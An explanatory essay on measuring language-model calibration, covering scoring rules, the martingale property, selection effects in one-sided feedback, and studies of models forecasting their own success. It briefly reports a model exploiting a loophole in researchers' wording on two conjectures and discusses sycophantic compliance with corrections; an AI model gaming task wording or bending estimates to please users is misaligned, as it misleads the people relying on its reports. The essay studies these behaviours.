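# Why correcting a language model in only one direction cannot show whether it is calibrated

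## What are calibration, overconfidence and underconfidence?

A forecaster is calibrated if the probabilities they give match how often the events happen. For example, it should rain on 70% of the days for which a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, and the same should hold for the forecaster's other percentages. Researchers now apply the idea to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their answers vary a lot in quality, and a user who knew how likely each answer was to be right would know which ones to check.

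Suppose a user asks a model how long a small coding job will take it. The model answers ten minutes but finishes in two. The user pastes in the log, points out that the estimate was five times too high, and asks about the next job, which is roughly the same size. This time the model answers three minutes. Overestimates like the first one are common. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested four families of models on 68 tasks and found that their advance estimates were four to seven times too long, often minutes for work that took seconds.

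Three minutes is clearly a better guess than ten. To tell whether the better guess shows that the model is well calibrated, we need to define a few terms.

Here, an estimate is any number a model gives for something that can be checked, such as the chance that its answer is right, its success rate on a set of tasks, or the time a task will take. A revision is the model's estimate after feedback minus its estimate before. In the exchange above, the revision is minus seven minutes. It can be calculated from the two estimates without knowing the true value.

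Judging a model's calibration requires comparing many of its estimates with the truth. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a well-calibrated model assigns a probability of 80%, it is correct 80% of the time. One wrong answer at 80% doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated, since one in five such answers should be wrong. Time estimates can be tested the same way if they come with probabilities. Of all the jobs that a model gives an 80% chance of finishing within five minutes, about 80% should finish in that time.

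A model is overconfident when its average confidence, meaning its estimated probability of being right, is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when it is lower. An estimate can be too high without being overconfident. If a model predicts that a task will take it ten minutes and finishes in two, it has overestimated the time but, if anything, underrated itself. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separated three meanings of overconfidence: overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to other people, and being too precise in one's beliefs. The first is the closest to what most studies of language models measure. People show both the first kind and its opposite, overestimating their performance on difficult tasks and underestimating it on easy ones.

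### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer four-option questions and give a whole number from 0 to 100 with each answer, where 100 meant complete certainty and 25 meant a random guess. This works with any model, including commercial ones whose inner workings are closed to outsiders. But the number is also text written in response to a prompt, and the researchers warn that it may partly reflect instruction-following or the framing of the question, as well as the model's uncertainty.

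Confidence can also be measured from the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) scored each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long. These probabilities depend on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang tested five models on four sets of questions, keeping the answers fixed and changing only the preceding text. After a bare question, the average score was 0.149, and it was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. After the prompt that had originally produced the answers, the average was 0.732, and it was above accuracy in all 20. The same answers could therefore make a model look underconfident or overconfident, depending on the text before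 them.

It also matters when a model gives its estimate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models for their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python coding tasks before any attempt, had them attempt the tasks separately, and subtracted the true success rate from the predicted one. This method would not work with reasoning models, which can solve a whole task in hidden reasoning before giving an estimate. *Blind Spots* (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. It asked for an estimate based only on the task description, because that estimate can guide how much effort to spend or whether to hand the task to a stronger model.

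*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes estimates made before an attempt from those made after it. Before the attempt, the model should estimate how often it would solve the problem if it tried many times, and afterwards it should estimate how likely its particular answer is to be right. Suppose a model solves a problem on six attempts out of ten. An estimate of 60% before the attempt is exactly right. If the attempt then goes badly, an estimate of 20% may also be exactly right, so the model's estimate can fall by 40 points without either estimate being wrong.

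Estimates also depend on who is doing the task. *AgentTime* (2026) found that Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, estimated that a skilled human professional would take about four times as long as it would on the same tasks. If a user's wording doesn't make clear who is doing the work, an estimate that looks far too high for the model may be reasonable for a human professional.

### Four measures and ten answers

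In this example, a model answers ten questions. It assigns 90% confidence to five answers, four of which are right, and 50% confidence to the other five, two of which are right. For each answer, p is the model's confidence, and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy:

signed gap = average of (p − c)

Mean confidence is 70% and accuracy is 60%, so the signed gap is +0.10. The plus sign means overconfidence.

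Expected calibration error, or ECE, compares confidence with accuracy separately at each level of confidence. One sorts the answers into bins, often ten bins of equal width, and takes the difference within each bin without its sign. Then one averages, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |mean confidence in the bin − accuracy in the bin|

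The answers given with 90% confidence are right 80% of the time, and those given with 50% confidence are right 40% of the time. Each bin is off by 0.10, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier score = average of (p − c)²

Each of the four right answers at 90% adds 0.01 to the total, and the wrong one adds 0.81. The five answers at 50% add 0.25 each, whether right or wrong. The total is 2.10, or 0.21 per answer.

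AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The six right answers and four wrong ones here make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2. The AUROC is therefore (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

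Now keep the same ten answers, right and wrong as before, and change only the confidence.

| Confidence in the first five (four right) | Confidence in the other five (two right) | Signed gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | +0.10 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 70% | 30% | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
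| 90% | 30% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |

A model that gives 90% and 50% is overconfident and one that gives 70% and 30% is underconfident, but they have the same ECE because taking absolute values removes the sign. If a researcher reports only that ECE fell from 0.10 to 0.02, the reader cannot tell whether the model had been overconfident or underconfident. Michael and colleagues reported the signed gap next to ECE for this reason. For predictions between two classes, *V-ECE* (2026) instead splits the calibration error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part, which add up to the total.

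The signed gap can be zero even when a model is miscalibrated, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The model with 90% and 30% is overconfident on half of its answers and underconfident by the same amount on the other half. ECE detects these errors only because they occur at different levels of confidence. Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to all its answers in history and mathematics, but is right 90% of the time in history and 50% in mathematics. If it gives equal numbers of answers in the two subjects, the signed gap and ECE are both zero. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) found that such patterns, where the error depends on the kind of input, were common across twelve language models and four benchmarks.

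The model that answers 60% every time is perfectly calibrated by both measures, since 60% of its answers are right, but its estimates don't help anyone decide which answers to check. Finlay and colleagues give this as a reason not to rely on ECE alone. The model lacks discrimination, the ability of estimates to separate successes from failures, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models assess themselves, also distinguishes calibration from discrimination. AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the estimates. A model could lower every estimate by 10 or 20 points without changing its AUROC.

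### Why the Brier score counts errors in both directions

Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the score in 1950 in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Forecasters who knew how their superiors would grade them could do better by "playing the system" than by reporting what they expected, and Brier wanted a score that would give them no reason to. He wrote that a forecaster who put down only 0% and 100% without the skill to justify it would be "fooling nobody but himself". He tried the score on ten rain forecasts from a period in which it rained three times. The forecasts scored 0.19, while a forecaster who gave a 30% chance every time would have scored 0.42. These figures are twice what the modern formula gives, because Brier added up the errors for both "rain" and "no rain".

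The modern name for this property is propriety. A scoring rule is proper, in the definition of Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. It is strictly proper if no other report does as well. The proof for the Brier score takes one line, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, give it in the course of designing a forecasting contest for AI agents. Let q be the true probability that an answer is right and p the stated one. The answer is right with probability q, at a cost of (1 − p)², and wrong with probability 1 − q, at a cost of p². So

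expected Brier score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change the second term. The first term is zero when p equals q, and it grows at the same rate whether p is above or below q. If the true probability is 70%, a report of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while reports of 90% and 50% both have an expected score of 0.25.

Without the squaring, a forecaster could get a lower (better) score by exaggerating. If the score were the absolute difference between p and the outcome, and q were 70%, the honest report would average 0.42 and a report of 100% only 0.30. A score that penalized only overestimates would be worse still, because a forecaster could reduce it to zero by answering 0% every time.

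The Brier score measures discrimination as well as calibration, though people sometimes read it as a measure of calibration alone. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use a decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, in which the score equals the uncertainty of the outcomes plus a miscalibration term minus a discrimination term. In the ten-answer example, the uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. For the model with 90% and 50%, the miscalibration term is 0.01 and the discrimination term is 0.04, so the score is 0.24 + 0.01 − 0.04 = 0.21. For the constant 60%, both terms are zero, so the score is 0.24. A perfectly calibrated model can therefore have a worse Brier score than an overconfident one. Models can also have the same Brier score but differ in calibration, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues found with two models that both scored 0.103 but had ECEs of 0.069 and 0.086.

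None of these measures can be applied to the exchange about the coding job, which contains two estimates and only one known outcome. Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy, could also explain the lower number, and it is separate from calibration. Compliance is a narrower behaviour in which the model revises in the direction the feedback implies, whether or not the feedback gives it reason to. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that opposing advice moved confidence about 2.6 times as far as the laws of probability warranted.

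## Why can evidence of overestimation alone not identify a calibrated model?

Suppose a model gives itself a 70% chance of success on each of 100 tasks and succeeds on 70 of them, so it is perfectly calibrated. Each of its 30 failures, viewed alone, still looks like an overestimate by 70 points, and each of its 70 successes looks like an underestimate by 30 points. Over all 100 tasks these errors cancel, since 30 × 0.70 and 70 × 0.30 both equal 21.

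A user picks ten of the failures, shows them to the model, and points out that it gave itself a 70% chance of success on each. The signed gap on those ten tasks is +0.70, which looks like severe overconfidence. If the user had picked ten successes instead, the signed gap would have been −0.30 and the same model would have looked underconfident.

### How the user chose the ten failures

How far should the model lower its estimate? We can work this out with a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate. Beta(7,3) has a mean of 0.70, and it treats the model as if it had already seen seven successes and three failures. After a random sample with s more successes and f more failures,

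new estimate = (7 + s) / (10 + s + f)

If the model treats the ten failures as a random sample, its estimate falls to 7/20, or 0.35. A representative sample of ten tasks would have contained seven successes and three failures, leaving the estimate at 14/20, or 0.70.

It should also stay at 0.70 if the model knows that the user went looking for failures. The user could have found ten of them whether the true success rate was 50%, 70% or 80%, so finding them doesn't help to tell these rates apart. (To be exact, ten failures in 100 tasks would be hard to find if the success rate were above 90%. Taking that into account lowers the estimate to 0.69.)

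The model that drops to 0.35 was perfectly calibrated and now has a signed gap of −0.35 on future tasks, but someone who reads only the conversation would see only that it accepted a correction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) discusses a simpler case in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*. A coin lands heads either two thirds of the time or one third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin is biased towards heads could now be almost anything, depending on why the speaker reported those flips. If the speaker chose the three flips before seeing them, the probability is 8/9. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 1/17. If the speaker would have named three heads whenever there were at least three,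 it is about 59%, close to the initial 50%. The user with the ten failures is like this last speaker.

*Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) gives a general condition for when people can ignore how someone selected the facts they hear. The chance of hearing a statement must be the same in every situation where the statement is true. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random, and the paper shows that it holds rather rarely. In one of the paper's examples, two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will die. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer names b. If the jailer chooses at random when both b and c will die, a's chance of death is still 2/3, because the jailer could have named someone whatever a's fate was. Prisoner a would wrongly get 1/2 by considering only the fact that b will die and ignoring how the jailer chose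 whom to name.

A model that does fall to 0.35 isn't necessarily reasoning badly. It may have assumed that the user chose the tasks at random, and 0.35 is correct under that assumption. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) studies the same problem with people as the learners and a chatbot as the source of the evidence. It proves that a Bayesian (someone who updates by the rules of probability) who mistakes selected examples for independent ones will grow more confident without getting closer to the truth. Batista and Griffiths then asked 557 people to discover a rule about number triples, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. When the chatbot gave random examples of the rule, 29.5% of people discovered it, compared with 8.4% when the chatbot was told to pick examples that fitted each person's current guess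 and 5.9% with its default behaviour.

A model should still take selected evidence into account. Yudkowsky warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss arguments one dislikes, and in the comments on the essay he adds that it matters when a one-sided speaker runs out of things to say. If a user searches through 100 tasks for failures and finds only two, the model should raise its estimate, even though the user showed it only failures.

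### Three models and four kinds of feedback

Even if the user shows the model a fair sample instead of hand-picked examples, the model's response is hard to interpret, because very different models would respond in the same way.

Consider three of them. One weighs evidence correctly. Another is compliant, and follows any correction that the user implies, in either direction. The last lowers its estimate whenever someone challenges it. All three start at 70%, and the user can give them four kinds of feedback:

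- Valid evidence of overestimation, such as a random sample of ten tasks with only four successes. With the Beta(7,3) prior, the correct new estimate is 11/20, or 0.55.
- Valid evidence of underestimation, such as a random sample with ten successes out of ten. The correct new estimate is 17/20, or 0.85.
- Invalid feedback, such as a bare assertion that 70% is too high, or too low, from a user who knows nothing about the tasks.
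- A neutral challenge, such as a request to think again.

| Model | Valid evidence of overestimation | Valid evidence of underestimation | Invalid feedback | Neutral challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs evidence correctly | Down | Up | No change | No change |
| Follows any implied correction | Down | Up | Moves in the implied direction | No change |
| Goes down whenever challenged | Down | Down | Down | Down |

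All three models lower their estimates after valid evidence of overestimation, so a lower estimate can't favour any of them. An observer who initially thought the three were equally likely should still think so afterwards. The conversation about the coding job, in which the model cut its estimate from ten minutes to three, has this problem.

If the observer adds valid evidence of underestimation, they can identify the model that always lowers its estimate. The other two both raise theirs, so the observer still can't tell which one weighs the evidence correctly and which one just complies. Invalid feedback can separate them, because only the compliant model changes its estimate in response.

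A researcher could tell the three models in the table apart without ever suggesting that an estimate was too low. A neutral challenge exposes the model that always goes down, and a baseless claim that the estimate is too high exposes the compliant model. But another model might weigh criticism perfectly and ignore baseless claims and neutral challenges, yet also ignore good evidence that it has underestimated itself. It would match the model that weighs evidence correctly in every test except valid evidence of underestimation. Over a long series of fair feedback, its estimates would drift downwards because it would count its failures and not its successes.

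A symmetric design is therefore necessary to identify a model that weighs evidence correctly. The measures of signal detection theory, which separate sensitivity to evidence from a general bias in one direction, also require cases of both kinds. A symmetric design isn't sufficient, though, because real models don't match the three in the table exactly and may behave differently from one question to the next. A researcher therefore needs many items of each kind.

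### The martingale property

There is also a mathematical reason to be suspicious of estimates that always move the same way. A martingale is a sequence of random quantities in which the expected next value always equals the present one. A Bayesian's probabilities for a fixed event form a martingale. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the successive estimates, then

E[pₜ₊₁ | p₁, …, pₜ] = pₜ

where E means the average over everything that could happen next. The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* derives this in two lines. Let H be the hypothesis and E some evidence that may or may not turn up. Then

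P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E) = P(H | E) P(E) + P(H | not E) P(not E)

The left side is the present estimate, and the right side is the average of the two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities. If a forecaster expects to be less confident tomorrow, on average, they should be less confident today.

In the running example, the model's estimated chance of success on the next task is 70%. A success would move the estimate to 8/11, or 0.727, and a failure would move it to 7/11, or 0.636. The probability-weighted average of the two is 0.7 × 0.727 + 0.3 × 0.636 = 0.70.

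Bayesians can sometimes predict the direction of their next revision, though people often summarise the property by saying they can't. The model here has a 70% chance of revising its estimate upward, but its expected revision is zero because the rarer downward revision is larger (6.4 points against 2.7). A researcher who counts how many estimates rose and fell, but ignores the sizes of the revisions, can therefore find a "bias" in a perfectly good forecaster.

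*Beliefs Across Time*, a lecture on forecasting by Denain and Steinhardt, connects calibration to whether forecasts change in a predictable direction. Suppose that every Monday a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain that Friday, and every Tuesday lowers it to 20%. The Monday forecasts are calibrated only if it rains on 80% of Fridays, and the Tuesday forecasts only if it rains on 20%, so they can't both be calibrated. A forecaster who says 50% every Monday, then 60% on half of the Tuesdays and 40% on the other half, could be calibrated on both days.

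If a model's average confidence on a set of questions falls from 70% to 50% after feedback, at most one of these figures can match its accuracy. We can't tell which from the fall alone. The model may have been overconfident before or it may be underconfident now, and we can only find out by checking its answers.

Denain and Steinhardt also state a limit on how much a Bayesian's estimates can swing. The expected sum of the squared changes is at most p(1 − p), where p is the first estimate. For a first estimate of 70%, this is 0.21. Suppose a model goes from 70% to 50% and back three times as a user alternately criticises and reassures it. Its average change is zero, but its squared changes add up to 6 × 0.04 = 0.24, which is above the limit. If it does this on every question, it can't be updating correctly.

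The property no longer protects a model when a designer decides in advance that all the feedback will push its estimate down. With ordinary feedback, a model with a 70% success rate gets a failure three times in ten, and a model with a 40% success rate gets one six times in ten. This difference pulls each model's estimate towards its true rate. If the designer shows only failures, both models get the same feedback. If the first model treats these failures as ordinary results, its estimate will fall to 0.35 after ten of them and to 7/40, or 0.175, after all 30 in the original set, even though its success rate is still 70%.

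Such a model would fail a martingale test badly, even though it had applied Bayes' rule (the formula for updating on evidence) at every step. Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, explains that revisions must average out to zero only for agents with correct beliefs about how the evidence reaches them. If there are finitely many possibilities and the agent starts by giving each a nonzero probability, any pattern of later beliefs is consistent with Bayes' rule and some mistaken view of where the evidence comes from. A model might therefore fail the test because it updates badly, or because it updates well but from a wrong assumption about how the researcher chose the evidence. One-directional feedback makes the wrong assumption more likely, since most people who show a model its results don't say that they left out the good ones.

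### The Martingale Score

Researchers have tested language models for the martingale property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, checked whether a model's predictions stay the same on average when it first fills in some of the missing data itself. They found that the models violated the property in controlled experiments with synthetic data. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) also tests whether a model's successive predictions form a martingale as it adds to its own text.

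He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, wanted a measure that would work on realistic questions, including ones with no known answer. They asked whether a model's first belief predicts how it will revise that belief while reasoning. For each question they took the prior belief b and the revision Δb, and fitted a straight line:

Δb = β₀ + β₁b + error

The Martingale Score, M, is the slope of this line:

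M = Σ(Δbᵢ − mean of Δb)(bᵢ − mean of b) / Σ(bᵢ − mean of b)²

If the martingale property holds, the slope should be zero. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to be revised upwards relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a slope of 0.10, a belief of 80% would on average be revised 6 points further upwards than a belief of 20%. A negative slope means that beliefs tend to move towards the middle.

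He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question: forecasting questions from prediction sites, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a paper. The models either reasoned step by step or debated copies of themselves. Another model, usually GPT-4o, then estimated from the reasoning how likely each step made the answer seem. The researchers didn't ask the tested models for probabilities.

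With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting, 0.086 on paper decisions and 0.103 on contested opinions. These figures are for a single step, so the effect may add up over a long chain of reasoning. Telling the models to be critical of their prior opinion made little difference (an average of 0.072, against 0.075 with no instruction), but debate reduced the score. On forecasting questions, scores further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores. He and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't establish this link for paper decisions, and suggest that the conference's own decisions may be too noisy to serve as ground truth.

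These results concern models that were thinking a question over without new outside evidence. There are several problems with using the score on a model's revisions after feedback, although it may be appealing there because it requires no answer key.

The most serious limitation of the Martingale Score, M, is that it measures only the slope of the line relating a model's revisions to its starting estimates. Suppose a model lowers every estimate by 20 percentage points when challenged, so that 90% becomes 70% and 50% becomes 30%. The revision is the same at every starting point, so M is zero, a perfect score. The fall appears only in the intercept, β₀, which is −0.20. The martingale property requires both the slope and the intercept to be zero, so anyone who uses the score on feedback should report the average revision next to it.

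Measurement error also matters. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, showed that noise in the measured beliefs pushes the slope below zero even for a perfectly rational agent. If a first measurement happens to come out too high, the next will probably be lower, and it will look as if the agent has corrected itself. For a rational agent the slope tends towards

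−σ² / (V + σ²)

where V is the variance of the true beliefs and σ² is the variance of the noise. If the noise has a tenth of the variance of the beliefs, the slope is about −0.09, as large as many of the scores that He and colleagues reported but in the opposite direction. (Noise of this kind can't explain their positive scores, which it would have made smaller.) Claude Opus 4.8 first noticed the bias while searching for bugs, although its proposed fix was incomplete. Akke and colleagues corrected for it by using the belief from one step earlier, whose noise is unrelated to the noise in the current revision. In a simulation of a rational agent, the uncorrected slope was −0.035 and the corrected one was 0.002.

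A study with one estimate before feedback and one after has no earlier step to use, but the researcher could create one by asking for the first estimate twice, in separate conversations. Asking twice would be a good idea anyway, because if the researcher selects the items with the highest first estimates, many of those estimates will fall when the model is asked again, even without feedback.

With their correction, Akke and colleagues found the opposite of entrenchment. They had five leading models choose laboratory experiments in batches and showed them the results of each batch, using data from earlier chemistry and biology research. The models updated too much on new data at every step, and most strongly at the first. The two studies don't contradict each other, since He and colleagues looked at models reasoning without new data. But together they make it hard to say that language models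 generally update too little or too much.

Finally, the score doesn't measure calibration. A model that never revises its estimates scores zero, however wrong they are. He et al. cite Molavi for the claim that the martingale property defines Bayesian rationality, but Molavi shows that this holds only if the agent has correct beliefs about how the evidence reaches it. That assumption is usually false in a one-directional design.

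### What correction in one direction can still show

Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, complained in 1631 that the courts took everything as proof of guilt. They counted a bad life as proof, but also a good life, because they believed witches pretend to be virtuous. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* uses this story to argue that an observation can support a hypothesis only if its absence would have counted against it. When a model has just seen valid evidence that its estimate is too high, failing to lower the estimate would count against its being calibrated. A one-directional design is most useful for detecting this failure.

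All three models in the table lower their estimates on such evidence, so a model that doesn't is none of them and is failing to use evidence it should use. How much this shows depends on the strength of the evidence relative to the model's prior. Four successes in ten should move the mean of a Beta(7,3) prior from 0.70 to 0.55. But if the model's 70% estimate were based on the equivalent of a thousand earlier tasks, the same ten results should move it only to 704/1010, which rounds to 0.70, and leaving the estimate at 70% would be correct. To show that a model fails to update when it should, a researcher has to use evidence that would move any reasonable prior.

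The size of the revisions is partly informative. Suppose different copies of the model each see a random sample of ten tasks, with six, four or two successes. The correct estimates are 0.65, 0.55 and 0.45. A model that takes off 20 points after any complaint will give 0.50 in all three cases, so the researcher can rule out good updating without ever correcting the model upwards. But a compliant model may also make bigger cuts when the user implies a bigger error, so estimates that match the correct ones don't rule out compliance.

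Varying the amount of evidence also helps. Four successes in ten tasks should move the estimate to 0.55, while 40 in 100 should move it to 47/110, or 0.43, even though the success rate is the same. A model that copies the rate it sees would estimate 40% both times, so a model that gets both estimates right is doing more than that. But it could still respond well only to evidence that its estimate is too high, and ignore evidence that it is too low.

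A downward revision can also be correct for reasons that a researcher has established separately. Suppose that on a random sample of tasks a model's average confidence is 85% and its accuracy is 70%. Its signed gap is +0.15, so its estimates ought to come down on average. A researcher can predict this without contradicting the martingale property, which restricts what is predictable from the model's own information, because the researcher has information that the model lacks. *Information Validates the Prior*, an economics paper, proves more generally that, under certain conditions, if Anne and Bob start with different estimates, Anne should expect more informative evidence to bring Bob's average estimate closer to her own. If the researcher's lower figure comes from representative outcomes, the researcher can reasonably expect good evidence to move the model's estimates towards it, and worry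 if it doesn't.

The researcher still has to check whether the corrected confidence matches the model's accuracy. If a model is right 70% of the time and its average confidence falls from 85% to 70%, the signed gap between confidence and accuracy closes. If its confidence falls to 50%, the gap becomes −0.20, which is further from zero than the original 0.15. Someone who checked only whether confidence fell would count both results as successes.

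The correction in the coding job was probably in the right direction. Garikaparthi found that models tend to overestimate how long tasks will take them, so there was good reason to think ten minutes was too long even before the user pasted in the log. The log gave further reason, since the next job was about the same size. But a model that cut any estimate by 70% after a complaint would also have answered three minutes, and it would have cut a correct estimate by the same percentage.

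## Where does one-directionality enter real studies?

Correcting a model in only one direction is usually the unintended result of an ordinary decision about which problems to include, how many of them the model can solve, when to ask for a second attempt, or how to question an answer.

### Testing only high estimates

Mathematicians who use AI would like to know whether a model that expects to solve an open problem probably will. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. The researchers asked the model to list 100 open conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. The conjectures had to come from geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved spaces, and half had to be little known and half moderately well known. The model gave each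 conjecture a probability on August 12 and worked on them until September 1.

The researchers left out 13 of the 100 problems. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, three were not clear true-or-false questions, and on two the model had found a loophole in the researchers' wording. On the other 87, the average forecast was 0.617, so the model would have solved about 54 if its forecasts were calibrated. It solved nine, or 10.3%, with proofs that a computer checked in the Lean proof language.

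| Forecast | Conjectures | Mean forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 (5%) |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 (5%) |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 (18%) |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 (38%) |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The model was clearly overconfident about these conjectures. Its signed gap was +0.51, and the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 5.5% to 18.5%, far below the lowest forecast it could give. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

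The design didn't force this result. If the model had solved 70 of the 87, it would have looked underconfident. Choosing problems by their forecasts also does much less harm than choosing them by their outcomes, as the user who collected ten failures did. A calibrated model solves 60% of the problems it gives a 60% chance of solving, whichever other problems the researcher leaves out.

But the result applies only to forecasts of 50% or more, which Khaitan and colleagues list as a limitation. Suppose a model forecasts a 60% chance of success on half of its problems and solves 50% of them, then forecasts 10% on the other half and solves 20%. Its average forecast and its success rate are both 35%, so its signed gap is zero. A researcher who tested only the forecasts of 50% or more would find a gap of +0.10 and might conclude that the model is overconfident in general. Low forecasts also leave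 more room for underconfidence, since a forecast of 10% can be up to 90 points too low but at most 10 points too high.

This matters if someone uses the results to correct the model. ChatGPT's forecasts would have to be cut to about a sixth, from 0.617 to 0.103, to match its record. The same cut would lower its forecast for a conjecture from 20% to about 3%, and the study doesn't show whether that would be an improvement.

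The request may have caused some of the overconfidence too. A model asked to find 100 conjectures with at least a 50% chance might write 50% next to one it would otherwise have given 30%. Consistent with this, 42 of the 87 forecasts were in the lowest band. But the request can't explain all of the overconfidence, because the forecasts in the 70s and 80s were also much too high.

Of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 0.75, the model solved four, compared with five of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.714, above the 0.5 expected by chance. Khaitan and colleagues suggest that the forecasts could help mathematicians choose what to work on.

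This evidence is weak, though, because there were only nine successes and several came from closely related problems. When the researchers resampled related problems in groups, using a slightly larger set of 92, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes chance. They also didn't record how much effort went into each problem, so they can't rule out that the model spent more effort on the ones it rated highly. On the other hand, the 50% cutoff may have lowered the AUROC, because the model never had to separate conjectures it rated as hopeless from those it rated as promising.

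### Starting above the true success rate

Unlike Khaitan and colleagues, Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut gave models feedback on their forecasts, in the second experiment of *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*. They offered each model nine contracts, one after another, each to write a piece of Python code. A correct submission earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The model estimated its chance of success on each contract and decided whether to accept it. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether it had succeeded. Earlier contracts and results stayed in the conversation.

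The researchers fixed the success rate at 50%. From earlier tests they had 271 tasks that every model solved and 193 that every model failed. A series of nine tasks, each solvable or unsolvable, can follow 2⁹ = 512 patterns. They used each pattern once, so exactly half of the tasks at every position were solvable. On average, a model that accepted everything or declined everything would break even, and a model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract.

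The models started with average estimates above 50%. They then saw both successes and failures, so the feedback wasn't one-sided in the way that a list of failures is. But the average estimate could only get closer to the truth by going down. (A single estimate could rightly go up, if the model had underrated its chances on a solvable task.)

Barkan and colleagues describe two contrasting models in detail:

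| From the first contract to the ninth | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | Almost unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Share of contracts accepted | Almost unchanged | Fell to about half by the fifth contract |
| Average profit | Stayed near zero | Rose |
| AUROC | Rose slightly | Did not improve |

The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, but their AUROC rose only slightly. AUROC fell in several smaller models. Every model's average estimate was still above 50% at the ninth contract.

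A model can earn more just by lowering all its estimates, without learning which tasks it can do. Suppose there are 100 contracts, half of them solvable. The model gives 90% to 30 of the solvable ones and 15 of the unsolvable ones, and 80% to the other 55. It accepts any contract with an estimate above 50%, so it accepts all 100 and makes nothing.

Now suppose the model takes 35 points off every estimate. The 90s become 55s and the 80s become 45s, so it accepts only the 45 contracts it had originally put at 90%. It succeeds on 30 and fails on 15, for a profit of $15. Its average estimate falls from 84.5% to 49.5%, almost exactly the true rate. But the AUROC is still 0.65, because the order of the estimates hasn't changed. The model is no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Lowering its estimates lets it profit from the ability it already had.

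This is roughly what happened to Sonnet 3.5, except that its estimates fell much less than its acceptances. Barkan and colleagues inferred from the models' decisions that all of them were risk averse, accepting contracts only at better than even odds. A small fall in confidence could then push many contracts below that threshold. An abstract for a workshop version, *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?*, attributed the better results of the Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 to "increasing their risk aversion". On either account, the models accepted fewer contracts without getting much better at choosing which ones to accept.

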